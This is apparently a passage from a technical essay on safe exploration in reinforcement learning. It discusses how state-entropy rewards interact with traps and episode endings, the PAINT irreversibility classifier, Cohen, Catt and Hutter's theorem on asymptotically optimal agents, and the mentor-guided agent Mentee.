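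The smoothed entropy rewards from the running example show both cases. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward received at every step forever is worth 100 times as much as the same reward received once. The second row of the table subtracts $\log 100$ from every reward, as happens when the agent minimises relative entropy to a uniform target.

| Reward | Room, per step | Unvisited trap, per step | Total for staying out | Total for entering, if the run continues | Total for entering, if the run ends |
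|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed entropy | 3.6 | 9.9 | 360 | 990 | 9.9 |
| The same minus $\log 100$ | -1.0 | 5.3 | -101 | 530 | 5.3 |

If runs never end, the subtraction lowers every total by the same amount, so the agent enters the trap under both rewards. If the run ends at capture, the first reward keeps the agent out, because it would gain 9.9 by entering and lose 360. Under the second, staying alive has a negative total, so the agent enters as soon as it can. It still does so when the trap is fully familiar and gives a reward of -1.0 like everything else, because receiving -1.0 once is better than receiving it forever.

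With continuous states, the sign of the reward can depend on the choice of units, as it did for motor commands under path entropy. Suppose a robot spreads its time evenly over a table 0.5 m by 0.5 m, and its reward at each step is minus the logarithm of the density of its visits. The reward is -1.39 if distance is measured in metres and 7.82 if it is measured in centimetres. If falling off the table ends the episode, the robot does best to fall off at once with metres and to stay on with centimetres.

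APT avoids this problem because it adds 1 to the distance before taking the logarithm, so its reward is never negative and ending the episode can only take rewards away from the agent. But this protection is weak once the rewards have shrunk. In the earlier example, the agent would still give up future rewards worth 1.0 for a single visit worth 2.4.

Designers can often keep an agent out of the traps that the simulator detects by using positive rewards and ending each episode at capture. But the designer has to tell the simulator which events count as capture, so the agent's caution comes from that list and covers only the events on it. If the simulator ends episodes when the robot tips over but not when it wedges itself under a table, ending episodes gives the agent no reason to avoid going under the table.

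Xie and colleagues use a penalty that works whether rewards are positive or negative. They give an agent in an irreversible state a constant reward slightly below the lowest the environment ever gives, and treat that reward as continuing forever. Any action known to lead there is then worse than any action that keeps the agent in reversible states. This method also needs someone to label which states are irreversible, and their work gives an idea of how much labelling it needs.

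### Agents that ask for help

PAINT, a method by Xie and colleagues, trains a classifier to predict whether a state is irreversible. The agent asks a person for a reset when the classifier's predicted probability that the agent is stuck exceeds 50%. The person then also labels the states visited since the last reset. Every state before a reversible one is reversible and every state after an irreversible one is irreversible, so the person can use binary search and label 25,000 steps by checking about 15 of them.

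They tested the method on simulated tasks, three of which had long stretches without routine resets:

| Task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug to a goal position | Dropping the mug outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto the back | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, the agent needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, and fewer as training went on. Earlier methods that could also request resets needed up to 15 times as many. MEDAL, which can't request resets, had only ten scheduled ones and made no meaningful progress.

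Even with an explicit penalty for irreversible states and a person to label them, these agents needed dozens or hundreds of resets before they had learned. They pursued a task rather than state entropy, so the counts don't measure how often a state-entropy agent would get stuck. An agent that aims to visit everything would presumably need at least as many resets, because it has no goal that keeps it near a familiar route.

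Getting stuck also helped the agent learn. In a fourth task, a maze with trenches, the agent switched to random actions once it estimated that it was trapped, which gave it more varied examples of irreversible states. Xie and colleagues found that it learned less efficiently without these random actions. A robot's owner would not want to collect examples this way if each one meant a broken robot.

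At the end of training in the maze, the classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everything else as irreversible, including many places the agent could have returned from. This helped with the task because the agent did not need to go there, but it would seriously hurt a state-entropy agent. If a classifier wrongly ruled out 79 of 99 rooms, the highest possible entropy would fall from 4.595 to 2.996.

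Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the agent can lose because of the classifier's mistakes. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the extra penalty is negligible, the loss is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ is the classifier's largest error in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $20{,}000\,\delta$, and the highest possible total reward is 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of that total, the error would have to be no more than 0.00005 in every state. The classifier is least reliable for states unlike any it has seen, which are the states that a state-entropy agent tries to reach.

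### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of reward-seeking learners, the need to get stuck in order to learn follows from what the learner is supposed to achieve rather than from a weakness of particular algorithms.

They consider "asymptotically optimal" agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time. The standard sounds modest because it doesn't count past mistakes. An agent in a trap can easily meet it, since no policy does better from inside the trap.

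The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that in the true environment the agent can't reach a situation where its future reward approaches the maximum for ever. Under these conditions, and with no restarts, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either bring about any given event or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". A slightly weaker version holds for weakly optimal agents.

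The proof shows that the agent must try everything, and infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after the hundredth attempt.
2. Some other environment is identical up to that point, but gives the maximum reward for ever after attempt 101.
3. In that environment the agent would miss the reward for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent must therefore keep trying every course of action, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming back.
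5. If one of them destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to 0.

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 4 in 100,000. The agent can escape these odds only if the dangerous opportunity stops coming up, which is why the theorem has its second outcome. Cohen and colleagues argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing the ability to destroy itself would mean an enormous loss of ability in general.

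The theorem concerns sums of rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to state-entropy agents. A similar argument does apply to any state-entropy learner that must come close, in every possible environment, to the highest per-run entropy available from its current position. An untried door might lead to a far larger region, so the learner has to try it. In a small Markov process with fixed transitions, one attempt is enough to learn where the door leads, but if it leads to a trap, the learner can't get back out.

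This matters less if nobody needs a guarantee that covers every possible environment. Engineers usually know a lot about the environment in advance, and they could give up the guarantee so that the robot survives. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest looking for weaker guarantees that don't doom the agent.

### Where the missing caution could come from

One source is prior knowledge. Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, needn't try everything. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent's prior puts a 50% chance on that time never coming. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, because its expected value is at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a later attempt at step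 100 fails, the action is so unlikely to ever give a reward that trying it again isn't worthwhile.

A state-entropy agent with a prior would also stop exploring at some point. Suppose it maximises per-run entropy over unlimited time, has 100 rooms and faces an endless supply of unfamiliar doors. Each door leads to a one-state trap with probability $q$, and otherwise to one new room from which the agent can return. If the agent opens $k$ doors and then stops, its expected score is

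$$(1-q)^k\,\log(100+k).$$

For small $q$, this is highest when the number of rooms $n$ satisfies $n\log n \approx 1/q$. With $q = 0.1\%$, the agent opens about 90 doors, accepting a total risk of about 9%, and leaves the rest shut. With $q = 1\%$, it opens none. The objective produces this caution without a penalty for traps. But the designer has to supply $q$, and an agent that starts with $q = 0.1\%$ when the true value is 10% would almost certainly be trapped before opening its ninetieth door.

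An agent can also learn about traps through outside help. Cohen and colleagues list several forms used in earlier work, including copying an expert, asking for help in unfamiliar situations, exploring in a simulator first, and letting a teacher intervene. Their own agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise pursues reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over control tends to 0, and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, if its effective planning horizon is bounded.

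They tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid with traps that gave a reward of -30 at every step forever, and dispensers that usually gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The experiment was small and the mentor knew every trap, so it does little more than demonstrate the mechanism. The proof also doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe, because Mentee can still enter a trap if it acts on a wrong belief while pursuing reward.

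A mentor's help would conflict with a state-entropy agent's objective. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent studied by Kosoy that follows a strict rule and takes an action in a given state only after the mentor has taken it there. In the running example, such an agent would stay out of the trap for as long as the mentor did. But if the mentor had shown it only 60 of the 99 rooms, its entropy would be at most 4.094 instead of 4.595, and it couldn't enter the other 39 rooms, which would have the highest reward for exploration.
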